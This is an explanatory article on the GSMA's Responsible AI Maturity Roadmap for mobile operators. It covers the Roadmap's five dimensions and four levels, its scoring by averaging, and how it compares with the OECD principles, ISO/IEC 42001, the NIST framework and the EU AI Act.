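# The GSMA Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap for mobile operators

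## What is the Roadmap, and why did the mobile industry produce it?

The GSMA Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap is a self-assessment tool for mobile operators, the companies that run mobile networks and sell service on them. The GSMA, the operators' trade association, published it on 17 September 2024. Operators use it to rate how well they govern their own use of AI, on a four-level scale, and to decide what to improve. "Responsible AI" means the principles, roles, processes and controls that an organisation uses to try to keep its AI lawful, safe and fair.

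The GSMA had 1,176 members in November 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). More than 750 are operators and nearly 400 are other companies in the mobile business, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). The association runs the MWC trade shows, lobbies governments on matters such as spectrum and tax, and hosts the working groups that write the industry's shared technical documents, including those on roaming. It is not-for-profit overall and is funded by events, services and membership fees. Executives of large operators sit on its board and set its direction, so operators helped to write the scale they now use to rate themselves.

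### What operators do with AI

Operators use AI to answer customers, find network faults, catch fraud and target their marketing. *The AI Ethics Playbook* (2022), an earlier GSMA guide, sorts the common uses into three groups. The first is running the network, which includes monitoring it in real time, predicting which equipment will fail and keeping it secure. The second is dealing with customers through virtual assistants and automated pricing. The third is selling other companies insights from the operator's data, for example for location-based marketing or new approaches to credit scoring.

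In its *Best Practice Tools* (2024), one of the documents that accompany the Roadmap, the GSMA also makes the head of human resources answerable for responsible AI practice in recruitment and performance evaluation.

The stakes differ a great deal between these uses. An operator may waste a site visit because of a wrong prediction about a mast, but a person may lose a loan or a job because of a wrong inference about them. Commercial interest in AI is strong. Chambers reports in *AI, security and connectivity drive mobile industry growth, says GSMA* that 45% of operators now treat AI-enabled revenue as a strategic priority.

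### What a maturity model rates

A maturity model is a scale of stages on which an organisation rates how developed its practices are. If an operator has bought a customer-service chatbot, for example, someone using the Roadmap assesses the operator rather than testing the chatbot's answers. They check whether the operator has published AI principles, whether it keeps a list of its AI applications, who is responsible for what, and how it vets its suppliers.

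An operator could therefore reach a high level while one of its systems treats some customers unfairly, and one with hardly any paperwork could have a sound model for predicting faults. Good practices should make bad systems rarer, but the rating does not measure whether they do.

Even adopters, the operators that have committed to use the Roadmap, do not always distinguish assessing an operator's practices from evaluating its AI models. On *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI*, the GSMA's web page for the Roadmap, Turkcell's chief executive, Ali Taha Koç, describes it as a means to "rigorously evaluate our AI models" and to assess their reliability. The Roadmap contains no procedure for doing so. Its closest items cover whether the operator has its own procedures for validating and monitoring models. The GSMA has a separate project for evaluating models, Open Telco Benchmarks.

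Operators want something fairly modest from such a scale. The consultancy McKinsey interviewed senior leaders at operators worldwide for *Responsible AI*, an article it published after the Roadmap's launch. Most of them hoped to begin with a maturity model, an easy tool to score where the company stands, and then summarize the results for executives with a list of things to do. Few were using one, mostly because few were available. McKinsey also found that without an agreed framework, operators tended to add a rule here and there as each new legal requirement arrived.

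### From company principles to a common scale

Some operators had written rules for their own AI years earlier. Telefónica dates its ethical principles to 2018 in *Learn more about the tools key to guaranteeing responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. On the GSMA page, Claudia Nemat, Deutsche Telekom's board member for technology, says her company's guidelines also date from 2018, and Koç says Turkcell's date from 2020.

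The GSMA (2019) then recommended a set of AI principles to operators working on its Big Data for Social Good projects, which used operators' data to support the UN's development goals. The Playbook of January 2022 was a much larger effort and is the Roadmap's direct forerunner. It starts from the premise that many organisations had by then drawn up ethical principles for AI but were finding them hard to put into practice. To address this, a group of operators worked with the GSMA to produce seven principles, a structure for making decisions, and a questionnaire.

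The questionnaire is for a single AI system. The people closest to that system, often its product managers, answer questions on each principle with the help of a "responsible AI champion", a colleague whose job is to think about what could go wrong. Most cases end there. If the champion is still worried, the case goes to an ethics committee of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others. A few serious cases then go to an executive board, which decides whether the project proceeds.

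Much of this came from what individual operators were already doing. Telefónica had a three-step escalation of this kind. Telstra, the Australian operator, had a risk council that reviewed AI projects from first idea to deployment, and Orange had appointed a council of 11 outside experts. All three companies later became some of the Roadmap's leading backers.

The Playbook gave companies little help in assessing themselves as a whole. It began with 12 questions for this purpose, such as whether the company had a risk management system and whether its product managers understood the principles. Each question had a box for notes but no scale, so a company could not tell from its answers whether it was far behind or nearly done. A similar checklist on the GSMA's toolkit site is confusingly titled *Responsible AI roadmap*, but it is separate from the Roadmap and has no levels or scores.

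By 2023 the GSMA was also making the case to governments for common rules. In *The mobile industry and AI* (2023), it argued that clear principles and safeguards, ideally consistent across countries, would give companies certainty and let AI products benefit from economies of scale.

Operators took the next step through the AI for Impact Taskforce, where they work with the GSMA on AI. The Taskforce had 21 operators when the Playbook appeared and now has 30, with two billion connections in over 100 countries, according to the GSMA's page on the *AI for Impact Task Force*. Axiata, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Telstra championed the Roadmap, and others contributed.

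In the Roadmap, the GSMA (2024) credits the Taskforce as its partner and McKinsey as the source of "insights". It describes interviews with experts and with operators' responsible AI champions, who helped create and evaluate the framework. The GSMA also consulted the operators in the Taskforce, and a smaller responsible AI group reviewed the draft and agreed the design. The GSMA says more than 20 experts took part in the review.

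The GSMA credits only the operators and McKinsey by name for work on the Roadmap, and lists no regulator, consumer group or academic body. When the Roadmap launched, the chair of the GSMA's board, José María Álvarez-Pallete, was also chief executive of Telefónica. The Roadmap therefore reflects what operators thought desirable and feasible. That does not make its content wrong, and people who run AI governance inside operators know things that outsiders do not.

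### What the GSMA published

The launch package had four parts. The Roadmap proper is a slide document with the reasons for the exercise, the scale, and the method for assessing oneself. (On the GSMA's website it now goes by the name "RAI Roadmap Methodology", RAI being short for responsible AI.)

The *Step-by-Step Guide* (2024) lists the tasks that take an operator from one level to the next. It begins with four things a newcomer needs: principles, defined roles, a register of AI applications, and criteria for choosing suppliers. According to the guide, a simple Excel template is enough for the register at this stage.

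*Best Practice Tools* uses material from leading operators to show what practice at the highest level could look like. It includes a table of who should do what, from the chief executive to the data scientist, and a list of questions to ask suppliers. Its examples cover seven of the Roadmap's 20 detailed items, so for the other 13 an operator has to rely on the descriptions and tasks in the other two documents. The GSMA issued an updated version in October 2025.

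The fourth part is an online tool that an operator uses to work out its level. The 2024 documents already link to a self-assessment tool, and the trade publication Total Telecom described an assessment tool on launch day, in *Nineteen mobile operators sign up to GSMA's new ethical AI roadmap*, so it was not new when the GSMA mentioned one in its report on 2025.

### The reasons the GSMA gave

The Playbook had argued largely from human rights. It said that AI systems draw inferences about people that can affect their health, employment and access to resources, so companies have a duty to take care. It mentioned profit as a further benefit. The Roadmap reverses this order, and its first sentence says that responsible use lets operators "fully realise the economic potential" of AI.

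The GSMA gives several reasons for thinking so. Customers stay with a company they trust, and new ones come to it. Careful handling of AI protects customers' data and lowers the risk of a public scandal or of breaking the growing number of AI laws. The GSMA also expects operators to adopt AI faster. It argued in its launch release that a common approach would give them the confidence to go ahead, and so to "unlock the technology's full value more quickly". McKinsey compares this to driving a car, which can go faster if it has good brakes.

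The argument about speed is plausible for a company whose lawyers hold up every AI project because nobody has agreed what is acceptable. It is weaker for a company already deploying AI without much governance, because new reviews and registers are extra work, at least at first. The GSMA offered no figures from operators on either effect.

### McKinsey's estimate

In the headline material of its launch release, the GSMA refers to "an estimated $680 billion market opportunity". That figure is the top of a range given in the release's end notes, which attribute it to the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. The institute put the total impact of AI for mobile operators at between $450 billion and $680 billion, with a midpoint of $565 billion. The estimate adds up the value of the top 100 uses of AI that an operator could introduce, and the industry would need roughly 15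 to 20 years to realise all of it.

The headline figure is the top of the range, 20% above the midpoint and 50% above the bottom. The GSMA qualified it in the body of the release, writing "as high as $680 billion", but dropped the qualification on a later web page, *Why is responsible AI important?*, where it wrote that the impact "will be approximately $680 billion". Spread evenly over the period, the midpoint is roughly $28 billion to $38 billion a year for the whole industry worldwide.

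This is an estimate of what AI is worth to operators. It does not show what responsible AI is worth, which is the question that matters for the Roadmap. McKinsey tried to answer that one in its own article. Its consultants took 100 uses of AI and decided for each, in view of its risks, what level of responsible AI practice would be best. An application that handles customers' personal information, for instance, would call for the advanced level. Operators with the most advanced practices, they concluded, could deploy uses worth up to $250 billion by 2040, or 44% of all the value from AI in that period. (That implies a total of about $568 billion, so McKinsey was evidently working from the midpoint.)

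The $250 billion is still the value of the AI applications. Crediting it to good governance means assuming that operators with weaker practices would not use those applications or would fail with them. McKinsey's own findings cast some doubt on that assumption. Most of the operators it interviewed were at the two lowest levels of maturity, yet it reports that many operators have begun to use generative AI in marketing, sales and customer service and are saving significant sums. The article gives no example of an operator that earned more because it governed its AI better. The figure is best read as a rough measure of how much of the hoped-for value lies in the riskier uses.

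### The structure in brief

The Roadmap covers five areas of company practice, which it calls dimensions. Three of them are Vision, Operating Model and Technical Controls. The other two are Third-party Ecosystem, which deals with suppliers, and Change Management and Communications. The GSMA splits the five into 20 sub-dimensions, numbered 1.1 to 5.3. The operator rates itself on each sub-dimension at one of four maturity levels: Foundational, Evolving, Performing or Advanced.

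Fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy are principles, though they are easily mistaken for dimensions, particularly because the GSMA's launch release named them shortly after the actual dimensions. *Best Practice Tools* lists seven principles, citing the Playbook as its source, under sub-dimension 1.1, one of four within Vision. An operator that completes the assessment gets a single level for 1.1 rather than separate scores for fairness or privacy. That level depends on whether the operator has adopted principles of this kind and how far they have become part of the way it works.

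## What does the Roadmap ask of an operator, and how is the level worked out?

The Roadmap's 20 sub-dimensions mostly concern documents, committees and routines. For each one, the operator picks which of the four levels best describes its practice. It then averages the results.

| Dimension | Sub-dimension | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vision | 1.1 Responsible AI principles | Adopt principles that draw on international standards |
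| | 1.2 Executive sponsorship | Secure the support of senior executives, including a budget |
| | 1.3 Risk strategy | Decide how much AI risk the company will accept |
| | 1.4 Regulatory alignment | Comply with the laws that apply to its AI |
| 2. Operating Model | 2.1 Governance | Give a committee or forum oversight of AI |
| | 2.2 Risk processes | Identify, assess and reduce AI risks in a regular way |
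| | 2.3 Roles and responsibilities | Define who is responsible for what |
| | 2.4 Responsible AI talent | Recruit or train people with technical and ethical skills |
| | 2.5 AI development protocol | Follow a repeatable process that considers risk from the design stage |
| | 2.6 Tooling | Keep a use case registry and, later, run governance software |
| 3. Technical Controls | 3.1 Data management | Use trustworthy data and take care with sensitive details such as ethnicity |
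| | 3.2 Model risk management | Guard against inaccurate output, bias and models that get worse over time |
| | 3.3 Control environment | Put technical safeguards in place, such as limits on who can use a model |
| | 3.4 Monitoring and incident response | Watch systems in use and plan for failures |
| 4. Third-party Ecosystem | 4.1 Selection of third parties | Choose suppliers partly on their responsible AI practices |
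| | 4.2 Third-party data management | Set rules for how suppliers handle data |
| | 4.3 Monitoring and auditing of third parties | Keep checking suppliers after signing the contract |
| 5. Change Management and Communications | 5.1 Training | Teach employees the rules and practices |
| | 5.2 Culture and change management | Get employees to apply the practices in daily work |
| | 5.3 Communication | Tell staff, customers and partners about the commitment, and collect feedback |

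The three items in the fourth dimension apply to most of the AI that an operator buys rather than builds, because in *Best Practice Tools* the GSMA counts cloud companies, data aggregators and providers of large language models as third parties.

### The four levels

The GSMA defines each level in a single line. At Foundational, the operator has an initial awareness of responsible AI and four basic components. At Evolving, it has structured processes and has begun to build responsible AI into its work. At Performing, it has integrated its principles and backed them with robust processes and governance. At Advanced, its practices are "deeply embedded into the culture" and it manages risks proactively.

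Those lines are too general to rate anything by, so an evaluator has to rely on the more detailed descriptions. In many of them, an operator moves up by applying the same practice to more of its business. For example, under 2.5 it considers risks early in its pilot projects at Evolving, in most of its AI applications at Performing, and in all of them at Advanced. Under 5.1, it offers a basic course, then makes training compulsory for key roles, and finally for everyone. The entry level is undemanding, and on training an operator is Foundational once it has started "initial thinking" about a programme.

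Sub-dimension 3.4, monitoring and incident response, is a good example to follow through all four levels. An operator with a chatbot that tells customers what roaming will cost might track the share of answers that customers dispute. That share would be a key risk indicator, a measure the operator watches to notice when an AI risk is growing.

At Foundational, any controls are ad hoc and manual. If the chatbot starts quoting wrong prices, staff will probably hear about it from angry customers and improvise a fix. To reach Evolving, according to the GSMA's *Step-by-Step Guide*, the operator works out where monitoring matters most, has someone follow the indicators by hand, and starts an incident response plan. To reach Performing, it begins to automate the monitoring. It also completes the plan, with basic rules on who must be told about a failure, and makes the whole organisation aware of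 it. At Advanced, the indicators cover all the relevant areas, in real time where necessary, and people can step in. The operator also holds regular drills for AI failures and refines its plan.

The most important change for customers probably comes between the Evolving and Performing levels. An operator at Evolving may have only a draft plan for when something goes wrong.

### The four minimum requirements

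A newcomer first needs principles (sub-dimension 1.1), roles (2.3), a use case registry (2.6) and criteria for choosing suppliers (4.1).

The GSMA suggests forming a small working group to draft the principles, perhaps with an executive sponsor, a responsible AI champion and a lawyer. The group asks colleagues for comments and publishes the final version. Publishing on the company intranet is enough at this stage, so customers might never see the principles. The operator also writes down each role's duties, decision-making authority and reporting line. One person can hold several roles, which helps a small operator.

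The use case registry records each AI application's value, scope, owner, costs and risks, along with the data it uses. The operator trains the people who will fill in the registry, then enters the AI applications it already has. The registry is arguably the most useful of the four, since a company can't manage the risks of a system it doesn't know it is running. The operator also draws up criteria for suppliers on matters such as privacy and fairness, adds them to its normal selection process and teaches its buyers to apply them.

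The GSMA is not quite consistent about whether an operator with only these four things has reached the Foundational level. The Roadmap calls them the minimum requirements for reaching it, while the *Step-by-Step Guide* calls them initial steps on the way to "the full Foundational level".

### How ambition sets the target

The GSMA does not expect every operator to become Advanced. The target depends on the operator's AI ambition, meaning how widely, and for how consequential decisions, it plans to use AI. The GSMA describes four stages of ambition. Going by their definitions, they run in this order:

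- Exploring: the operator uses AI internally in some parts of the business, mostly off-the-shelf products.
- Experimenting: it runs autonomous AI systems, but only internally.
- Formalising: it uses AI in every part of the business, including human resources.
- Transforming: it also lets AI make autonomous decisions that affect customers.

In that order, the stages match the four maturity levels one to one, so an operator at the Transforming stage should be Advanced. The GSMA explains this only in general terms, as balancing innovation with safeguards, but an example makes the reason fairly clear. A system might cut off a phone line when the pattern of calls looks fraudulent, without an employee reviewing the case first. A mistake would leave a legitimate customer without service, and the system could repeat it on thousands of other lines before anyone noticed. An operator using such a system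 needs automated monitoring, a rehearsed response plan, and safeguards for each type of risk, and only operators at the Advanced level have all three.

The pairings lower down are harder to defend. Experimenting corresponds to Evolving, so an operator could meet its target while running autonomous systems inside its network without a finished incident response plan. Although those systems are internal, a network failure can affect people outside the company. Large European operators discussed such systems, often called agentic AI, at a GSMA forum in Oslo in November 2025. According to the GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI*, they considered it critical to have clear limits on what the systems may decide, real-time observation and well-defined escalation paths. In the Roadmap, an operator puts most of these measures in place at Performing or Advanced. Emilie Sirvent-Hien of Orange went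 further at the forum and said that with agentic AI, responsible AI "needs to be reinvented".

Human resources is another awkward case because it falls under Formalising, which corresponds to Performing, even though an AI system that screens out job applicants can harm a person as much as one that makes decisions about customers.

The operator also chooses its own ambition for the coming year, so a company that describes its plans modestly gets an easier target. It sets one ambition for the whole organisation, even if some of its applications are much riskier than others. On the GSMA's chart, an operator that falls short of its target has an "opportunity to improve".

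### The assessment, step by step

The GSMA proposes five steps and allows operators to vary them slightly.

1. The operator decides the scope. It can assess the whole organisation, a single operating company (typically its business in one country) or a single function.
2. It determines its AI ambition for the next year, which gives the target level.
3. It chooses an evaluator, who can be internal or a third party.
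4. It carries out the assessment with a small group, such as the head of responsible AI and the leads for legal, compliance, privacy and data. They read the descriptions, compare them with what the company does, and assign a level to each sub-dimension. The mean of those levels gives the result for each dimension and for the organisation.
5. It writes an action plan. For this it compares its current level with the target and with "relevant industry averages", and picks its next tasks from the *Step-by-Step Guide*.

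The GSMA recommends repeating the exercise at regular intervals, such as every year, or when the company's AI strategy changes significantly.

Comparing an operator with the industry average makes sense only if operators rate themselves in the same way. Claudia Nemat of Deutsche Telekom says on the GSMA's page for the Roadmap that the tool "creates comparability". But the GSMA reports that the Oslo forum revealed that each operator had modified its own maturity frameworks to suit its markets, regulators and culture. If two operators have each adapted the descriptions, "Performing" may not mean the same thing at both.

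### Evidence and proof points

The evaluator starts from the descriptions, interviews people where necessary, and then looks at documents. The GSMA lists 22 examples of evidence, including a statement of how much risk the company accepts, job descriptions, an incident response plan and training materials, and ties each example to a level. For example, the *Operating model* page lists the use case registry as a requirement for the Foundational level. For suppliers, the GSMA requires audit reports and compliance assessments at the Performing level.

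The 22 examples cover 17 of the 20 sub-dimensions. The three without examples are regulatory alignment, suppliers' handling of data and communication, so the evaluator has less information for judging them. The GSMA says it kept the list short to limit the work for operators, and that an evaluator can ask for more.

Nearly all of this evidence shows that a document or process exists. An incident response plan counts as evidence for 3.4 whether or not anyone followed it the last time a system failed. Monitoring logs and supplier audits come closest to showing what actually happens.

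The GSMA also suggests five "proof points", which are percentages that an operator can track and show to executives or outsiders:

- spending on responsible AI as a share of all AI spending
- the share of employees with responsible AI skills, as judged by managers or human resources
- the share of technical controls that run automatically
- the share of relevant supplier contracts that contain all the required responsible AI clauses
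- the share of employees who have completed responsible AI training

These are the most concrete figures in the Roadmap, but the GSMA says they "do not directly impact" the assessment, although its instructions for assigning levels tell evaluators to draw on them. To be Advanced on 4.1, an operator must have responsible AI clauses in all its existing and future contracts, so its share of contracts with such clauses should be at or near 100%. But the GSMA sets no threshold, and no rule stops an operator from reporting 40% and rating itself Advanced. None of the five percentages measures errors, complaints or incidents.

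### A worked example

The GSMA tells operators to take a mean but doesn't assign numbers to the levels, so the invented example below uses 1 for Foundational, 2 for Evolving, 3 for Performing and 4 for Advanced. The levels are listed in the order of the sub-dimensions, so the last figure under Technical Controls is for monitoring and incident response.

| Dimension | Levels assigned | Sum | Mean |
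|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 11 | 2.75 |
| Operating Model | 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Technical Controls | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Third-party Ecosystem | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Change Management and Communications | 3, 2, 3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| All 20 sub-dimensions | | 40 | 2.0 |

The overall mean is 40 divided by 20, or 2.0, so this operator is Evolving. If its ambition is Experimenting, it has met its target.

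The company is good at principles, training and communication, but weak on the things that limit the damage when a system fails. It has barely begun to vet its suppliers and may not have started on an incident response plan. An executive who saw only the company's result might miss this and conclude that little needs doing.

### Problems with the average

An average lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Here the operator has a 3 for training and a 1 for incident response. If those scores were swapped, the overall score would still be 2.0, but the company would be much better prepared for a failure. Training may make failures rarer, but it doesn't cover how to shut down a faulty system.

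One alternative would be to cap the overall level at that of the weakest dimension, which would make this operator Foundational. That would also be harsh, because the operator would get no credit for its other work until it had dealt with its suppliers, and its overall level might not move for years. The GSMA's method avoids this by also giving a score for each dimension, where the 1.0 for suppliers is easy to see. For a manager deciding what to do next, the dimension scores are much more useful than the overall one.

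The Roadmap also has no rule for rounding a mean score to a level. Technical Controls comes out at 1.5, halfway between Foundational and Evolving. An operator that is Advanced on 17 sub-dimensions and Foundational on all three that concern suppliers has a mean of 3.55 (71 divided by 20), which is Advanced if rounded to the nearest level and Performing if rounded down. Taking a mean also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so moving from a rough idea to a first training course counts as much as moving from Performing to Advanced.

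Each sub-dimension counts equally, so a dimension's weight depends on how many sub-dimensions it has. Operating Model has six of the 20, or 30% of the overall score, while the dimension covering suppliers has three, or 15%. The GSMA does not explain these weights. They make little difference in the worked example, where averaging the five dimension scores instead gives 1.98.

But 15% looks low for operators at the Exploring stage. They mostly use off-the-shelf products, so much of their risk comes from AI that others built. According to the GSMA, participants at the Oslo forum stressed that depending on opaque outside technology reduces an operator's control, and that contracts alone are not enough to manage this dependence.

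The lowest possible mean is 1.0, which is already Foundational. An operator with no registry has no lower level to choose for 2.6, so the arithmetic does not enforce the four minimum requirements. An evaluator could refuse to assign a level, but the GSMA doesn't say how to calculate the mean when one is missing. The lack of a lower level may be deliberate, since the GSMA says it built the levels to be "positively framed". In a 2021 survey of large organisations, the consultancy BCG gave its lowest stage the blunter name "lagging" and put 14% of organisations there, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. A gentler label may encourage beginners to take part, but it also lets a company with almost nothing in place say it has reached a level.

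### Who does the rating

An operator may use its own staff as evaluators, and the GSMA's examples of people to involve include the head of responsible AI, so the person who runs the programme may help to grade it. Even an honest evaluator may grade too generously, because people who have spent a year writing a policy tend to believe that colleagues follow it. According to BizTechReports, Steven Mills, the chief ethics officer of BCG's AI unit, said it was surprising how many organisations in the BCG survey were "overly optimistic" about their maturity. The survey is old and covered many industries, so it is only indirect evidence about mobile operators today.

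Insiders know which processes people follow and which exist only on paper, and an internal review is cheap enough to repeat every year. An operator that wants the result only for its own planning has little reason to inflate its level. It has more reason to do so if it shares the result with the board and "potentially the public", as the GSMA suggests. On the GSMA's page, BT's chief data and AI officer, Deepika Adusimilli, calls the framework "an independent way to verify" the company's approach, but it is independent only if someone outside BT does the assessment.

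The GSMA lets operators use a third-party evaluator, which would remove much of this worry if the evaluator asked for more than the minimum evidence. But the evaluator would still be rating the company's practices rather than its individual AI systems. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and used a maturity model that covers individual AI systems as well as the organisation. Such a model would let an evaluator record that a chatbot behaves badly even if the company is well run.

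## How does it relate to the OECD principles, technical standards and the EU AI Act?

The seven principles that the GSMA suggests for sub-dimension 1.1 overlap heavily with the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. For each GSMA principle, the table lists the closest OECD principle and a control from the GSMA's documents.

| GSMA principle | What it means | Closest OECD principle | Example of a control |
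|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Prevent discrimination against individuals or groups | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Bias tests |
| Transparency and explainability | Say when AI is in use, for what purpose and with what kind of data | Transparency and explainability | Standards for how interpretable a model must be |
| Human agency and oversight | Keep enough human control to prevent over-reliance on AI | Human rights and democratic values | Human review of outputs |
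| Accountability | Settle who is responsible for reporting and decisions | Accountability | Defined roles |
| Privacy and security | Protect personal data | Human rights and democratic values; robustness, security and safety | Limits on who can use a model and its data |
| Safety and robustness | Make systems work reliably for their intended purpose | Robustness, security and safety | Adversarial tests, in which staff try to make the system misbehave |
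| Environmental impact | Consider environmental effects throughout a system's life | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Tracking of energy use and carbon emissions |

The OECD text is broader than the GSMA's seven principles. Besides five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, it has five recommendations for governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change, which a list for operators hardly needs. But its principles also mention labour rights, inequality and misinformation. The GSMA's seven don't name labour rights, which would matter to an operator that used AI to monitor its call-centre staff. The OECD's 2024 revision also calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The closest the Roadmap comes is the incident response plan, which should cover how to contain a failure and recover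 from it.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) covers mostly the same topics and, like the GSMA's list, has separate principles for human oversight and sustainability. The closest match is a set of EU guidelines from 2019, in which experts appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI that correspond almost one to one to the GSMA's seven principles. None of these texts is legally binding on operators.

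### From principles to controls

These principles are too general to settle much without specific tests and rules. For fairness, the GSMA wants data scientists to check how a model performs for different demographic groups, and it names software such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. It also suggests a whistleblowing channel for biased output. For privacy, it lists access controls, anonymised data and running models on private systems, and it tells every employee to keep confidential data out of AI tools. Its suggested questions for AI suppliers also cover both principles, and include whether suppliers comply with data protection law, guard data against breaches and look for risks in their own systems.

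The GSMA gives no figure for how large a gap between groups is acceptable. If a credit model turned down young applicants twice as often as older ones, an operator that had run the bias test would still have to decide whether the gap was unfair or reflected real differences in repayment.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses the risks, and considers how its AI could affect individuals and society. It chooses controls, checking them against a list of 38 in an annex and justifying any it leaves out. It then audits itself, has its management review the results, and corrects any problems. An outside body can audit all this and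 issue a certificate, which has no levels.

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. NIST does not issue certificates for following it. An operator could apply the framework's four parts to the chatbot that quotes roaming prices by putting someone in charge of it (Govern), working out who relies on its answers and what a wrong one would cost them (Map), tracking the error rate (Measure), and fixing or withdrawing the chatbot if the rate is too high (Manage).

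In the Roadmap, the GSMA says its tool "encompasses all the essential components" of both, but it provides no clause-by-clause mapping. The overlap is large, since all three documents cover roles, risk processes, suppliers and monitoring. But ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation seeking certification to carry out internal audits and management reviews, whereas the GSMA introduces internal audits only as a step towards the Advanced level on regulatory alignment. The standard also requires an assessment of consequences for individuals and society. The GSMA has operators assess risks mainly against their own risk appetite, although it asks an ethics officer to consider the people affected. The GSMA's claim is fair if it refers to the topics covered, but a good rating doesn't show that an operator would pass an ISO audit.

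The GSMA also compared its Roadmap with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and two other ISO documents on risk in a table dated May 2024. The four criteria were whether a framework goes beyond risk, has a documented process for self-assessment, includes maturity levels, and takes account of telecoms. The Roadmap is bound to do well on these because it is a maturity model written for telecoms. If the GSMA had asked whether an outsider can verify the result, ISO/IEC 42001 would have done better than the Roadmap.

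The table also describes all three ISO documents as having controls and guidelines for an external body to accredit, though two of them only offer guidance. It lists "subjective assessment without actionable tools" as a weakness of NIST's framework, but NIST publishes a playbook of suggested actions, and the Roadmap itself depends on an evaluator's judgement.

An operator can sensibly use the Roadmap to plan its work and ISO/IEC 42001 to have an outsider check that work. The GSMA seems to value such checks, because its questions for suppliers include whether they hold any certification of their responsible AI maturity.

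### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for individual AI systems. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most AI alone. The duties also depend on the company's role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

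Under the EU AI Act, an operator is often a deployer of the AI it buys and a provider of the AI it builds. The GSMA's *Policy Guide* (2024) to the Act warns that operators can also unintentionally become providers of a system they bought if they put their name on it or substantially modify it.

Four kinds of use matter most to operators.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text from May of that year, limits this category to companies that a member state has identified as critical entities, and to AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. This includes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not systems that optimise the network, predict its load or manage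 trouble tickets, or those used solely for cybersecurity.

**Hiring and staff management.** AI for recruiting people or for decisions such as promotion and dismissal is on the high-risk list.

**Credit checks.** So is AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

**Chatbots.** An ordinary customer-service chatbot is not high-risk, but customers must be told that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

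The GSMA's guide is not reliable on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. It omits credit checks and describes systems "purely accessory to human decision-making" as exempt. According to the European Commission, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. The Act's exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks and never applies to a system that profiles people.

### What changed in 2026

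In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI used in networks, hiring and credit checks from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

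The delay did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out, so the duty to disclose chatbots already applies.

Under the amendment, if a company puts a high-risk system into use before December 2027, the high-risk duties also generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. An operator could therefore run an old credit-scoring system for years without meeting those duties.

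For networks, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act so that AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, is not a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one. An autonomous system that could cut off emergency calls might be classified either way, and the Commission's draft, published before the amendment, does not settle the question.

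### An example: a handset on credit

Suppose an operator sells phones in monthly instalments and uses a supplier's AI system to score applicants on their income and payment history. The operator refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off.

Scoring customers who want to buy a phone on credit is probably a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft lists consumer credit scoring as an example and also mentions scores that decide access to telecommunication services, but it does not mention handsets. People need ordinary phones for work and banking, so the case for treating them as non-essential is weak. An operator might argue that an expensive phone is more like the travel loans and premium credit cards that the draft leaves out as non-essential. Even so, a system meant for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk under the draft.

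The operator is the deployer here. The table compares its main duties under the Act with what the Roadmap would have it do.

| Matter | What the Act requires of the deployer | What the Roadmap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on applicants | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results | Screen the application for risk and enter it in the use case registry |
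| Human oversight | Assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Define roles and choose a suitable level of oversight |
| Data | Make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative | Run data quality checks |
| Operation | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Track key risk indicators and keep an incident response plan |
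| The applicant | Tell applicants that the system is in use and, on request, explain its role in a decision | Tell customers about the company's commitment to responsible AI and collect feedback |

The supplier, as provider, has to document the system, manage its risks and assess whether it conforms to the Act. The operator would have those duties too if it had built the system itself. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

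The Roadmap's suggestions are sensible but too general to satisfy the legal duties beside them. If the operator skipped the impact assessment, it would be breaking the law, but in the Roadmap it might drop only one level on regulatory alignment, which would lower its overall mean by 0.05. A small operator could also meet every legal duty for its one high-risk system and still be Foundational on most sub-dimensions.

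### What a high level counts for in law

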